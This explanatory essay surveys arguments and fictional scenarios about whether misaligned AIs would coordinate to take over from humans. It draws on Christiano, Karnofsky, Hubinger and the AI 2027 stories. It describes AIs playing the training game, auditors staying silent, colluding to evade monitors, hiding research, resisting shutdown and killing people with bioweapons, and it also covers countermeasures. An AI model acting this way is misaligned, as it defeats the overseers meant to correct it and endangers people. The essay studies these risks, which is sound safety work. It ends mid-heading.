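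A reader asked Christiano why the AIs in this story seemed to be mostly on the same team, and whether they had coordinated, perhaps without communicating. Christiano didn't think they were all on the same team. He expected them to fight constantly in ordinary ways, as when the marketing AIs of McDonald's and Burger King compete for customers. But if many of the AIs would be better off with humans deluded, he thought they would tend to bring that about. He had no strong view on whether they would coordinate explicitly.

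Another reader asked why a security AI wouldn't expose the plan to seize the cameras for a large reward. Christiano replied that if AIs could explain the danger in terms humans understood, people could train some of them to do so, and wouldn't need much conflict between AIs. The takeover could work only if the plan looked acceptable to humans even after someone had pointed out every possible problem. In this story, then, making the auditors distrust each other would do little good unless humans could also understand their reports.

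Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, use three variables to tell stories of this kind apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and what goals the AIs have. Christiano's two stories match on the first two variables, since progress is gradual and many systems take over, but the AIs' goals differ. The influence-seekers in the first story want something that nobody meant to reward, which specialists call inner misalignment. The auditors in the second want a natural extension of what humans rewarded, or outer misalignment. Clarke and Martin also consider whether the AIs coordinate, but they don't need this to tell the scenarios apart.

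### Where Christiano parts from Yudkowsky

Christiano doesn't deny that AIs might cooperate more deliberately. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Dai suggested that some countries might let AI-run companies merge to gain an economic advantage, until one AI controlled a whole economy and turned on humanity. Christiano called this a risk factor that would compound the dangers he had described without changing their broad outline.

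Later in 2019, Christiano considered what humans could do if they had AIs they could trust. *The strategy-stealing assumption* supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that gains them about as much influence. He assumed this for the sake of argument, without claiming that it was established. If it holds, humans with trustworthy AIs could form coalitions as effective as any the unaligned AIs could form.

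Dai doubted that people could copy strategies that were too complex or subtle for them to understand, and expected an AI that deferred to its user to inherit the user's mistakes. Christiano answered that the AI he had in mind would take into account everything the unaligned AIs knew about which resources were useful. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Mergers are still a problem for the assumption, because humans may be unable to copy them if Dai is right that an AI under human control probably couldn't merge with one that isn't.

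Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) is partly a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He agrees that there is a good chance of an abrupt "coup" in which AIs permanently disempower humans, and that humans would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if extremely powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. He disagrees mostly about what happens before then.

Christiano doesn't expect AIs' reasoning about each other's code to matter much in their early cooperation. He thinks the first such systems will probably be messy, so an AI will have to study another by watching its behaviour, with the same kinds of tools and reasoning that humans use. He accuses Yudkowsky of identifying considerations that matter in the long run and then asserting, without argument, that they matter in the short run. If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky's reason in point 34 for thinking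 humans would be left out of AIs' deals doesn't apply to the first generations of AIs that could make them. Humans might still be slower than the AIs, but they would be using the same kind of evidence.

On checks and balances, Christiano says that Yudkowsky focuses on whether AIs have an incentive to cooperate with each other, but realistic safety proposals mostly don't rely on AIs' incentives. Developers can use gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step towards a better score, to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Training would then select for good criticism whether or not the critic benefits. Christiano adds that he may be misreading Yudkowsky's point 35, which might be a reply to weaker proposals made online.

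He also says that Yudkowsky's case depends on two claims that Yudkowsky doesn't distinguish. The first is that AIs will cooperate with each other, and the second is that training AIs on tasks humans can verify won't produce working checks and balances. Someone who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, and thought them independent, should put the chance that both are true at 64 percent. Christiano is fairly optimistic about verification, which he says is much easier than generation in virtually every field.

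Yudkowsky and Christiano also differ over timing. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs nanosystems and another checks them. Christiano argues that before any AI can use nanotechnology to overpower humans, other AIs will either have killed everyone in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. He also doubts that AIs would conceal their abilities for long, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things and would select against any that held back.

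That is some reassurance about a checker that keeps quiet during training, since another checker that raised the missing objection would score better and replace it. It's less reassuring about the influence-seekers in *What failure looks like*, which perform well for as long as that serves them. Such a checker could raise excellent objections for years and stay silent for the first time when a takeover was about to succeed. If the takeover worked, developers couldn't retrain it. They could run several different checkers, but if those had similar thresholds for staying silent, they might all do so at the same moment.

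## Karnofsky: a huge population of similar AIs

Both of Christiano's stories involve a very large number of AIs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimates how many there could be in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks readers to imagine that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he considers only whether the AIs would win. In later posts he discusses why they might coordinate. One reason he gives is that different companies may train their AIs in similar ways, which would give the AIs similar goals.

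### Several hundred million copies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had described AIs so much cleverer than people that they could invent decisive weapons or manipulate almost anyone. Karnofsky thinks AIs with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He takes his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI would need, and he assumes such an AI arrives around 2036.

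1. Training the AI takes 10^30 operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
3. The computing that went into training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each.

That is more than 1,000 times the number of employees at Intel or Google, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

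The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to run a copy. Karnofsky's figure is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Changing only this figure to the central estimate would cut the population to about 30 million. But he says that using all of the report's central assumptions would give more than 300 million copies, because the AI would arrive later and take more computing power to train.

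One commenter checked the estimate using a different method and came to mostly agree with Karnofsky's argument. They reasoned that having a language model write as much text as it learned from costs about as much as training it. They expected the population to grow quickly for a few years and then level off as developers ran short of new text.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is trained on 30 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and that a copy running all year produces 10 tokens per second, or about 315 million. The training budget would then pay for about 95,000 copies for a year. The commenter thought other factors could raise or lower the result tenfold, which still leaves fewer than a million. A developer could run more copies by spending more on running them than it spent on training. But if a company has a million AIs instead of 300 million, it matters much more whether other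 companies' AIs join them.

### Counting all the AIs together

Karnofsky says that having many companies and governments with AI doesn't protect humans if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. The total number and resources of AIs compared with humans then matter. He considers the idea that companies and governments might keep each other in check a reasonable objection to many horror stories about military technology.

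This is true if the AIs are all on one side, as Karnofsky asks readers to suppose. If three companies each run 100 million AIs and all of them revolt, humans face 300 million. If only one company's AIs revolt, humans face 100 million and have the other 200 million on their side.

His arithmetic and his answer to the balance-of-power objection also concern different groups of AIs. The 300 million are copies of one model, which one developer could run with the computing power it used for training, while the objection is about distinct AIs with different owners. Even perfect cooperation among the copies wouldn't show that they could count on AIs belonging to other owners.

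Karnofsky says little about how the AIs would coordinate. In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he writes that they seem to have many options, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. Email would let them discuss a plan, but it wouldn't give them a reason to believe each other's promises.

In Karnofsky's account, the AIs would mostly behave well while waiting for a chance to team up, much as people who want a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. They would need what he calls a headquarters, where they could run servers that humans couldn't shut down. To get one, they might recruit human allies with threats, deception or genuine promises of better treatment after the takeover. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) describes the possible result as a large coalition of AIs and humans.

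The genuine promises do not fit easily with Yudkowsky's point 34, in which humans are excluded from the AIs' deals. People might accept a promise they couldn't verify, as they often do with each other. But if AIs need human allies to obtain property and servers, some humans have something to bargain with, at least until the headquarters is running.

A commenter argued that waiting quietly for years would be too risky for an AI, because humans would keep building more AIs. By the time the technology existed for a successful attack, there would be so many competitors that any particular AI would have only a small chance of winning. This is a good argument against waiting if each AI wants to win alone, but if the AIs want the same outcome, each new one makes the revolt stronger and waiting more attractive.

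Another commenter noted that slave revolts have historically failed and thought that coordinating billions of AIs would require some kind of AI government. Haiti's revolt, which began in 1791, is the famous exception, but it took more than twelve years of war, and its leaders often fought each other. Copies with a shared goal might need much less government. So the AIs' similarity affects both whether they would revolt and how well they would do it.

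### Why similar training might put AIs on one side

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky thinks it possible that AIs with different goals would balance each other out, but says that counting on it "would make me very nervous".

His first reason is that AIs from different developers could still have a lot in common. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever a human judge approves of its answer. An AI that learns to say whatever the judge will believe does as well as an honest AI when the judge is right, and better when the judge is wrong. Training therefore favours the less honest AI at any company whose judges make mistakes. Karnofsky suggests that common training methods might consistently produce AIs that seek "digital representations of human approval", such as high ratings stored on a computer.

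His second reason is that AIs with different aims might still defeat humanity together and then fight over the world or agree to divide it. He thinks agreements between AIs could be easier to verify and enforce than agreements with humans. He adds that AIs might be willing to wipe out humans and radically reshape the world, which humans would be hard to persuade to accept. This last point explains why humans wouldn't join that deal, but not why the AIs would choose it over a less drastic deal with humans, which might give them most of what they wanted at much lower risk.

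Karnofsky says the most direct inspiration for his post was Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagines an AI called Alex that understands how its developers train it and how they think. As long as humans are in control, Alex can get the most reward by always appearing safe while secretly manipulating people in some cases. Cotra calls this "playing the training game."

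This step doesn't depend on which company trains Alex, so several companies that used the same method might all get AIs that play the training game. But an AI could have a reason to play it whether it wants high ratings, staples or power. The argument is therefore better evidence that the AIs would behave alike under supervision than that they would want the same thing afterwards.

When a reader asked why AIs should be expected to coordinate at all, Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the scope of his first post and had no clear answer. He suggested that AIs might share many goals, or might find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. He thought the probability of each was "at least reasonably high" if developers used highly similar processes to build them all.

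### Why rival companies might build similar AIs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that developers would probably build similar AIs. His argument, like Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies, depends on an AI costing far more to train than to run. If so, he argued, the company with the first advanced AI will run many copies of it, with small adjustments for different jobs, and most other organisations will buy or license it.

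Some governments may refuse to depend on another country's AI, but Hubinger expects them to copy the method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be very expensive. AIs will also help build their successors, which may inherit their aims. By the time less careful groups can afford to train an equivalent of the first AI, the leading systems should be well ahead of it.

Hubinger concludes that aligned and misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist at the same time. He also argues that misaligned AIs would find it easy to coordinate and could all wait for the same moment to defect, so humans might get no warning. If he is right, using AIs to check one another would be hopeless if they were misaligned, and there would be little need for it otherwise.

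A commenter accepted that the AIs would use similar algorithms, but doubted that this would make them equally aligned. The commenter expected fine-tuning, in which developers train a general model further on data for a particular job, to have a large effect on alignment. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and doesn't change its ultimate goals. He also expected unintended goals to be similar across training runs, because the same kind of training would favour the same simple substitutes for what developers wanted.

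Another participant supported Hubinger's prediction with an example from the Second World War. The German Messerschmitt 109, the British Spitfire and the Japanese Zero each had some advantages, but they were very similar compared with all the possible ways of building a flying machine. Rival AIs may well be similar too, since competitors tend to copy whatever works. But Spitfires fought against both of the other planes, so similar designs can serve opposing sides. We can't infer from this example which side an AI would take, because pilots decide where planes go, whereas AIs might have aims of their own.

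### Similar goals and shared goals

Whether similar AIs would take the same side depends on what each one's goal refers to. In the table, two AIs have both learned to seek human approval, and their goals would look nearly the same in a brief description.

| What each AI wants | Value it places on the other's success | After humans lose control |
|---|---|---|
| As many approval records in the world as possible | The same as its own | They have nothing to fight over |
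| As many approval records as possible in its own file | None | They compete for hardware unless they have a deal |
| Its own file kept safe at the maximum score | None | Both can be satisfied if neither threatens the other |
| A higher score than the other AI | Less than none | They remain rivals |

Only the first pair has a shared goal. The second and third pairs could still revolt together, but each AI would need to trust the other either to keep a deal or to leave it alone. The last pair has no reason to revolt together, because whatever raises one AI's relative position lowers the other's.

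Immanuel Kant tells a similar joke about Francis I of France, who supposedly said he wanted the same thing as Emperor Charles V. Both wanted Milan, and they fought several wars over it.

Karnofsky's own assumptions could lead to the last row as easily as the first. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he imagines one team using AIs to build a hugely successful snack company and another pushing its AIs to build a more aggressive competitor. He expects this kind of pressure to produce AIs with ambitious goals. But if training rewards each team's AIs for beating the other team's, it may also teach them to want the other team's AIs to lose.

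In a footnote, he excludes an even more self-centred kind of AI from his argument, one that wants power for itself but regards the version of itself running ten minutes later as somebody else. Such an AI would have little reason to work on a long plan with its future self, let alone with an AI from another company.

A commenter under Hubinger's post also raised the problem of self-centred goals, and pointed out that humans often fail to coordinate even though they are very similar. Hubinger accepted that AIs would probably have some such goals, at least when they served people who had them. But he expected AIs to be much more alike than humans. He also thought the most dangerous bargaining would be between aligned and misaligned AIs, which he didn't expect to exist together. Greater similarity is a good answer if coordination fails because people misunderstand each other, but it doesn't help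 when they understand each other perfectly and both want something only one of them can have.

The reader who asked Karnofsky about coordination worried that even a small difference between the goals of two powerful AIs might make them stop cooperating. Whether it would depends on how much each AI loses if the other's version of the goal wins out. Suppose each AI values a world run its own way at 100 and a world run the other's way at 95. If a war would destroy 40 percent of everything and each had an even chance of winning, fighting would be worth an average of 58.5 to each. Either AI would do better to surrender immediately and get 95.

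But a small difference in how a goal is defined could also make one AI's version worthless to the other. If one AI wants approval from living people and the other is satisfied with a recording of it, the second may fill the world with recordings that the first doesn't value at all. Surrendering is then worth nothing to the first AI, and fighting is worth 30, half of the 60 units that survive a war. The two could still divide the resources, but they would again need a deal. Similar training would have to produce goals whose differences don't matter much to the AIs, which is a stronger claim than that the goals look alike to us.

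### AIs with different owners

A commenter on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* thought "AI workers of the world unite" was somewhat unlikely. Corporations will want the AIs they run to serve them, and the commenter expected them to ensure this with other AIs and with tools for reading an AI's internal workings. Most arguments that AIs would collude assume that they can inspect each other's code or merge their goals. The commenter saw no clear reason why AIs with different owners would be transparent to each other in that way, whereas owners would obviously be examining their own AIs.

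The commenter still saw a risk to humans. Companies and states that run on AI might pursue goals of their own, and nobody knows how to align those with humanity either.

Karnofsky replied that the objection seemed to assume powerful methods for making an AI act as its company intended, and that there was no consensus that such methods would exist. He repeated that his post was only about whether AIs could win. The commenter answered that the objection didn't depend on powerful alignment methods. AIs would have to want to coordinate, be willing to and be able to, and every proposal the commenter had seen for creating trust between AIs would also help humans oversee them. The commenter asked whether, if AIs can email each other, a human could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan, and whether the overseers would read the mailboxes too.

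The commenter argues more generally that how hard it is for AIs to trust each other is related to how hard it is to align them, and that stories of AI takeover often treat the two problems as separate. If the AIs in a story can read each other's intentions but humans can't read any of theirs, the writer has to explain why.

One possible explanation is that AIs might be much better than humans at reading other AIs. But an AI's owners have better access to it. They can study its internal workings for as long as they like, while a rival company's AI normally sees only what it writes or does. Other commenters disagreed about whether owners could make use of this access. One expected that an AI substantially smarter than the tools for reading it would outmanoeuvre them, and another asked why people wouldn't use more capable AIs to build better tools.

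The suggestion that humans pretend to be an AI could work even if they couldn't read AIs' minds at all. Suppose an AI gets 10 units for obeying its overseers and an average of 20 for joining a real plot, but nothing if it accepts a fake invitation from them. It should accept an invitation only if the chance that it is real is greater than one half. Humans could easily send thousands of fake invitations, whereas a real conspirator takes a risk with every message.

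AIs might try to recognise each other by asking for something no human could write, but humans could have one of their own AIs write it. This would make it hard for AIs to recruit other AIs they didn't already know. It would do much less to stop AIs that already shared a goal and knew when to act, because they wouldn't need to recruit each other.

### Checkers that differ from what they check

Karnofsky lists AIs checking one another as one of his three main hopes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. In his August 2022 post, he also lists how such checks play out as one of the most important uncertainties, along with how cautious developers are and whether AI abilities jump suddenly.

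One of Karnofsky's examples concerns security holes in software. An AI with unintended aims might find a hole and keep it secret until it has found enough holes to exploit together. Karnofsky proposes rewarding some AIs only for finding and patching holes, and making several of them compete to find what the others have missed. But the hole will remain secret if all the competitors share the first AI's aims and stay silent too.

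Karnofsky recognises that checking could fail in this way, because even an AI whose job is to audit others might serve its own aims best by not telling humans about the most important problems. He would try to make coordination difficult by making the AIs different from one another, for example by giving some of them more limited abilities. A powerful AI would then have to deceive several other kinds of AI as well as the humans.

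He also suggests that an AI might find it harder to learn to deceive an auditor that resembles it than to deceive a human, because it would be like deceiving a copy of itself. But if Hubinger is right that similar AIs tend to have similar aims, such an auditor may also have the least reason to report what it finds. A developer could use similar auditors to find problems and different ones to catch the similar auditors when they stay silent, though the different ones would still have to be capable enough to notice.

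Karnofsky says he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent. He worries that AIs may eventually coordinate so well that using one to supervise another becomes hopeless. This could happen after such checks had worked for years, and the AIs might keep appearing honest and helpful while they prepared to take over.

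## Scenarios: deals between AIs of rival countries and companies

Karnofsky leaves open how AIs with different owners would come to act together. Scenario writers have to decide who approaches whom and on what terms. Playwrights and novelists were the first to write about the subject.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", a factory sells the same artificial workers to every country. When the workers begin to revolt, its director, Domin, plans to build a factory in each country. The new robots would differ in colour and language, and their makers would encourage them to hate robots from other factories. Before Domin can start, the existing robots form a worldwide organisation and kill everyone except one man. Domin's plan is a cruder version of Drexler's advice to use AIs with different histories and opposed objectives.

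In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, which then discovers a Soviet counterpart called Guardian. In the 1970 film version, the two computers start by exchanging simple arithmetic and soon share a language that no human can follow. When the two governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile, and the governments restore the connection. The computers then combine and take control of the world. They have little to negotiate because their makers gave both the job of preventing war.

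The blogger Scott Alexander sketched several slower takeovers in 2023. In one of them, AIs have their own money, while humans are poor and have little access to power. When a reader asked what the AIs' factories would make if humans couldn't afford to buy anything, another reader answered that they would make things for AIs, such as chips, batteries and robot bodies. AIs in an economy like this wouldn't need a pact, because they would only have to trade with each other, and each sale could be settled at once.

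### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) centres on a pact between AIs. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, which is a few months behind. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, an AI that does most of its research and secretly has goals of its own. Some researchers notice signs of these goals, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has a different ending for each result of the vote.

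In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain has older AIs monitor everything, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to keep up, and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. So the checks inside OpenBrain have failed before the Chinese AI becomes involved.

By early 2028, DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, is mildly superhuman. It recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. The two have somewhat different goals, so they "aren't trivially allies", but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

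Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is using DeepCent's AIs to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments give their own AI more control over factories and weapons. By the end of the year, the AI-run factories are producing a million new robots a month. Each government is watching the other country's AI, but the more urgent danger is that its own AI is working with that rival AI.

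In 2029, when both countries have huge arsenals, the AIs propose a peace deal in which the United States and China replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, that is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and international monitors watch each country replace its chips. Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. It inherits the goals of both and has no rival. It waits until mid-2030, when humans have become an obstacle to its expansion, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

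The monitors illustrate the exclusion premise because they can check whether each country has replaced its chips, but not what goals the AI on the new chips has.

### What holds the agreement together

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the early 2028 agreement in one sentence and refer readers to an appendix on "superintelligence-enabled coordination technology". The appendix contains two arguments.

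The first is that people or AIs who can align a superintelligence to a list of principles can also align one to a treaty. This is impossible today but, according to the appendix, will be easy once someone has solved alignment. In the scenario, Agent-4 has solved it. It worked out how its own network functions and rewrote much of it as readable, though very long, code. The scenario thus avoids the problem that AIs can't read each other's goals in a trained network by assuming a breakthrough that nobody has made.

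The second argument is that neither side needs to trust the other during the replacement. If one side breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the treaty-obeying AI on 30 percent of its own infrastructure, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Once most of the chips run the new AI, hidden data centres aren't much help either, because the AI in each country will hunt for them.

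This works well between equals but less well when one side is much stronger. In the table, the cheating side starts with either 100 or 500 units of computing power, the other side starts with 100, and both replace their chips at the same rate. The first number in each cell is what the cheating side still controls, and the second is everything it would have to fight.

| Chips replaced | Equal sides | Cheating side five times stronger |
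|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 against 100 | 500 against 100 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 350 against 250 |
| 40% | 60 against 140 | 300 against 300 |
| 60% | 40 against 160 | 200 against 400 |

Until 40 percent of the chips had been replaced, the stronger side could cheat and still have the advantage. To solve this, the stronger side could replace its first 40 percent before the weaker side begins. The weaker side could not win a fight during that time, so it would have little reason to cheat.

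The appendix doesn't explain what keeps the AIs loyal to each other in 2028, before any replacement has begun. Either could have given its own government evidence against the other. One guess is that each kept quiet because the other could have retaliated by exposing it. We also don't learn what DeepCent-2 gets. A footnote says that it may have somewhat different goals from Agent-4 and that the final "utopia" represents it too, but that the details didn't seem important. Those details matter to the solidarity claim, which depends on AIs with different goals finding a division that satisfies both.

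### Copies without a shared memory

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down at first, but it locks the memory bank that half a million copies have been using to share their thoughts. The copies now have to write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker AIs can read everything. They have trouble keeping up their earlier lies, which the researchers use to train a lie detector.

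The researchers then take versions of Agent-4 saved one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its research. All of them claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. This is correlated action because each chooses the simplest lie without consulting the others. But the versions contradict each other when asked for details, which helps reveal that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read AI minds and has been hiding its discoveries so that it could align the next AI to itself. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down.

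Details are harder to coordinate. If a question has ten equally plausible false answers and three isolated copies each pick one at random, they will all match only once in 100 tries. Identical copies might do much better, because they may all find the same lie the most natural. The researchers make this less likely by using versions from different weeks. AIs from different companies would have even less basis for guessing each other's answers, so if Kokotajlo and colleagues are right that copies need a private channel to keep a complicated story consistent, AIs from different companies need one even more.

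### A deal that includes some of the humans

OpenBrain then builds a series of AIs whose reasoning humans can read, at least at first, and ends up with an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4. By this time the government has merged the leading American projects, which gives OpenBrain five times as much computing power as DeepCent.

In June 2028, Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts and offer to prove it if they can see the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They do agree to have their own older AIs run tests that Safer-4 designed, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and the conversation gets no further. Safer-4 has in effect reported another AI for misalignment,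 and the report is true, but the Chinese don't trust the United States enough to believe it.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits, in a form that it could easily deny, that it is completely misaligned and would sell out the Chinese population cheaply. It might do this by putting hints into public writing that Safer-4 would understand and humans wouldn't. The two agree on these terms:

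- Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space, because it and the Americans are more powerful. DeepCent-2 gets the rest.
- Safer-4 can do more or less what it likes on Earth, which DeepCent-2 doesn't care much about.
- If Safer-4 wants to replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will allow it in return for a few more percent of space.
- Consensus-1, which the two AIs will design together, will enforce all of this, and no later order or retraining can override it.

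Consensus-1 also enforces a public peace treaty, which both governments see. DeepCent-2 tells China only about this treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. Around 2030, the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government.

In this ending, a misaligned AI betrays the humans it works for by joining other humans and their AI. The Americans have an AI that they can trust to negotiate for them, a possibility that one of the DeepMind researchers raised about point 34 of *AGI Ruin*. The exclusion premise is therefore false for the Americans, but it is true for the Chinese leaders, who have no such AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending second, as the most likely way for humans to keep control from the same starting point, and they don't recommend it as a plan.

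### The 2026 scenario with several American companies

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has no close American competitor. In early 2026, a researcher working with the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, wrote a new version of the scenario. It adds two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind OpenBrain. In this version, Agent-4 also resists when humans try to shut it down.

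Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned, and it wants an ally with computing power. It handles much of OpenBrain's security, so it is able to let Chinese hackers steal a full copy of itself, and it does. Deep-1, the AI that already runs most of the research at DeepCent, is also misaligned. It starts a few copies of Agent-4 and talks to them while avoiding DeepCent's monitoring.

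The two decide to cooperate and guard against betrayal through an arrangement that the scenario compares to a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of instances of both AIs work together throughout DeepCent's research. Unlike the merger Dai described, this one leaves two AIs with separate goals. The author explains that each would prefer to cooperate for now and betray the other once it could seize power alone. Neither ever becomes strong enough to do that, so they keep cooperating.

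Deep-1 and Agent-4 also share an ancestor, because DeepCent made Deep-1 by training a stolen copy of Agent-2, one of Agent-4's predecessors at OpenBrain. Their alliance is therefore a weaker test of the solidarity claim than an alliance between AIs that two companies had developed independently would be.

The third AI, Elaris's Elara-3, is aligned. After someone leaks a memo about Agent-4 to the press, the US president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to evaluate each other. They run hundreds of tests over a week, and Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its records, and it points to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. The human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

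The check barely works in the end, and it works because Elara-3 is honest. The scenario leaves open whether a misaligned Elara-3 would have reported Agent-4 or made a deal with it.

Chinese experts study the published results with help from Deep-1, which encourages them to doubt the case against its partner, Agent-4. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 anyway, but Agent-4 has sent others around the world. It then publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American power. It gains power as Cortés did, by recruiting people who are afraid of someone else. More than a dozen countries start using it, and some eventually let it run their weapons.

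By December 2027, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, now called Deep-2, estimate that they have a 10 percent chance of taking over together. If they planned to divide the world two to one in Deep-2's favour, as they later do, the alliance would give Deep-2 an expected 6.7 percent of the world and Agent-4 an expected 3.3 percent. Even with such a low joint chance, Deep-2 would do better to betray Agent-4 only if it had more than a 6.7 percent chance of winning alone, and Agent-4 would do better to betray Deep-2 only if its own chance were above 3.3 percent.

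The two AIs then contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50 percent of space, Agent-4 25 percent, and Elara-3 would manage the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House about the offer, and the White House accepts. The AIs again design a Consensus-1 to enforce a public arms control treaty and the secret division of space.

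These are surprisingly good terms for the two misaligned AIs. They had a 10 percent chance of winning everything, so they should have preferred any reliable settlement that gave them more than 10 percent, and they got 75 percent. Elara-3, the AI that represents humans, bargains badly because it cares about them. The author explains that it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. The other two have less to lose, because they expect the United States to overtake them soon.

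Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 will take nearly a year. For the first few months, governments have to shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and search for hidden data centres. Data centres then gradually come back online with devices that let inspectors confirm that nobody is training AIs there. From the spring, they also get the first of the new chips. The treaty could collapse at any time, and the two AIs remain ready to attack if it does. Even after Consensus-1 is running, the two AIs are only fairly certain that it will honour their deal.

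| Ending | AIs in the deal | Humans who know the real terms | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | None | The two AIs' joint successor gets everything |
| AI 2027, slowdown | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | American leaders | Safer-4 gets Earth and most of space, DeepCent-2 the rest |
| 2026 scenario | Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 | A few American officials | Elara-3 gets Earth and 25% of space, the others 75% of space |

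Only the race ending fully illustrates the solidarity claim. In the other two, the misaligned AIs betray the governments that rely on them, and how well a group of humans does depends mostly on whether an aligned AI represents it.

### Whether other AIs would defend humans

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that humans might survive even that scenario's "race" ending. He accepts its assumptions about technology for the sake of argument, but objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

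Vitalik starts with the biological attack. Suppose cleaner air cuts the spread of a virus by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together they cut it by a factor of 18. A virus that each patient would have passed to 15 people would then reach fewer than one on average and die out. He thinks a good chance that the attack would even partly fail might deter an AI that already has a lot of power, though he doesn't claim that these defenses would make humans safe.

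Humans would need help to build such defences so quickly, and he expects other AIs to provide it. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in our buildings. Likewise, a person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI should have a slightly weaker AI to analyse what the persuasive one says. He therefore wants several groups to have powerful AI, and thinks helping one well-meaning company win the race could make us less safe.

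In the race ending, however, the second-strongest AI is DeepCent-2, which has already made a deal with the strongest. Vitalik doesn't discuss that deal. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay for discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, where one commenter pointed out that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, and that the defences would have to come from them. The commenter said these AIs could simply fail to invent defences that would stop them, or produce poor ones, and doubted that having hundreds of AI companies would help if they all used similar methods and data.

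Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, thought this kind of sabotage would be risky for the AIs. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, OpenBrain could treat this as evidence of misalignment and train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could already list many things OpenAI should do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that OpenAI isn't doing the best of them, yet few people take this as proof of bad intentions. In the same way, an AI could visibly fund many defensive projects and leave out the ones that mattered.

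Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI. He thought this unlikely because he expected aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months. In the 2026 scenario, humans have this advantage because Elaris is only a month behind the leader and alignment is slightly easier. They keep Earth and a quarter of space.

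### Why the AIs wouldn't side with humans instead

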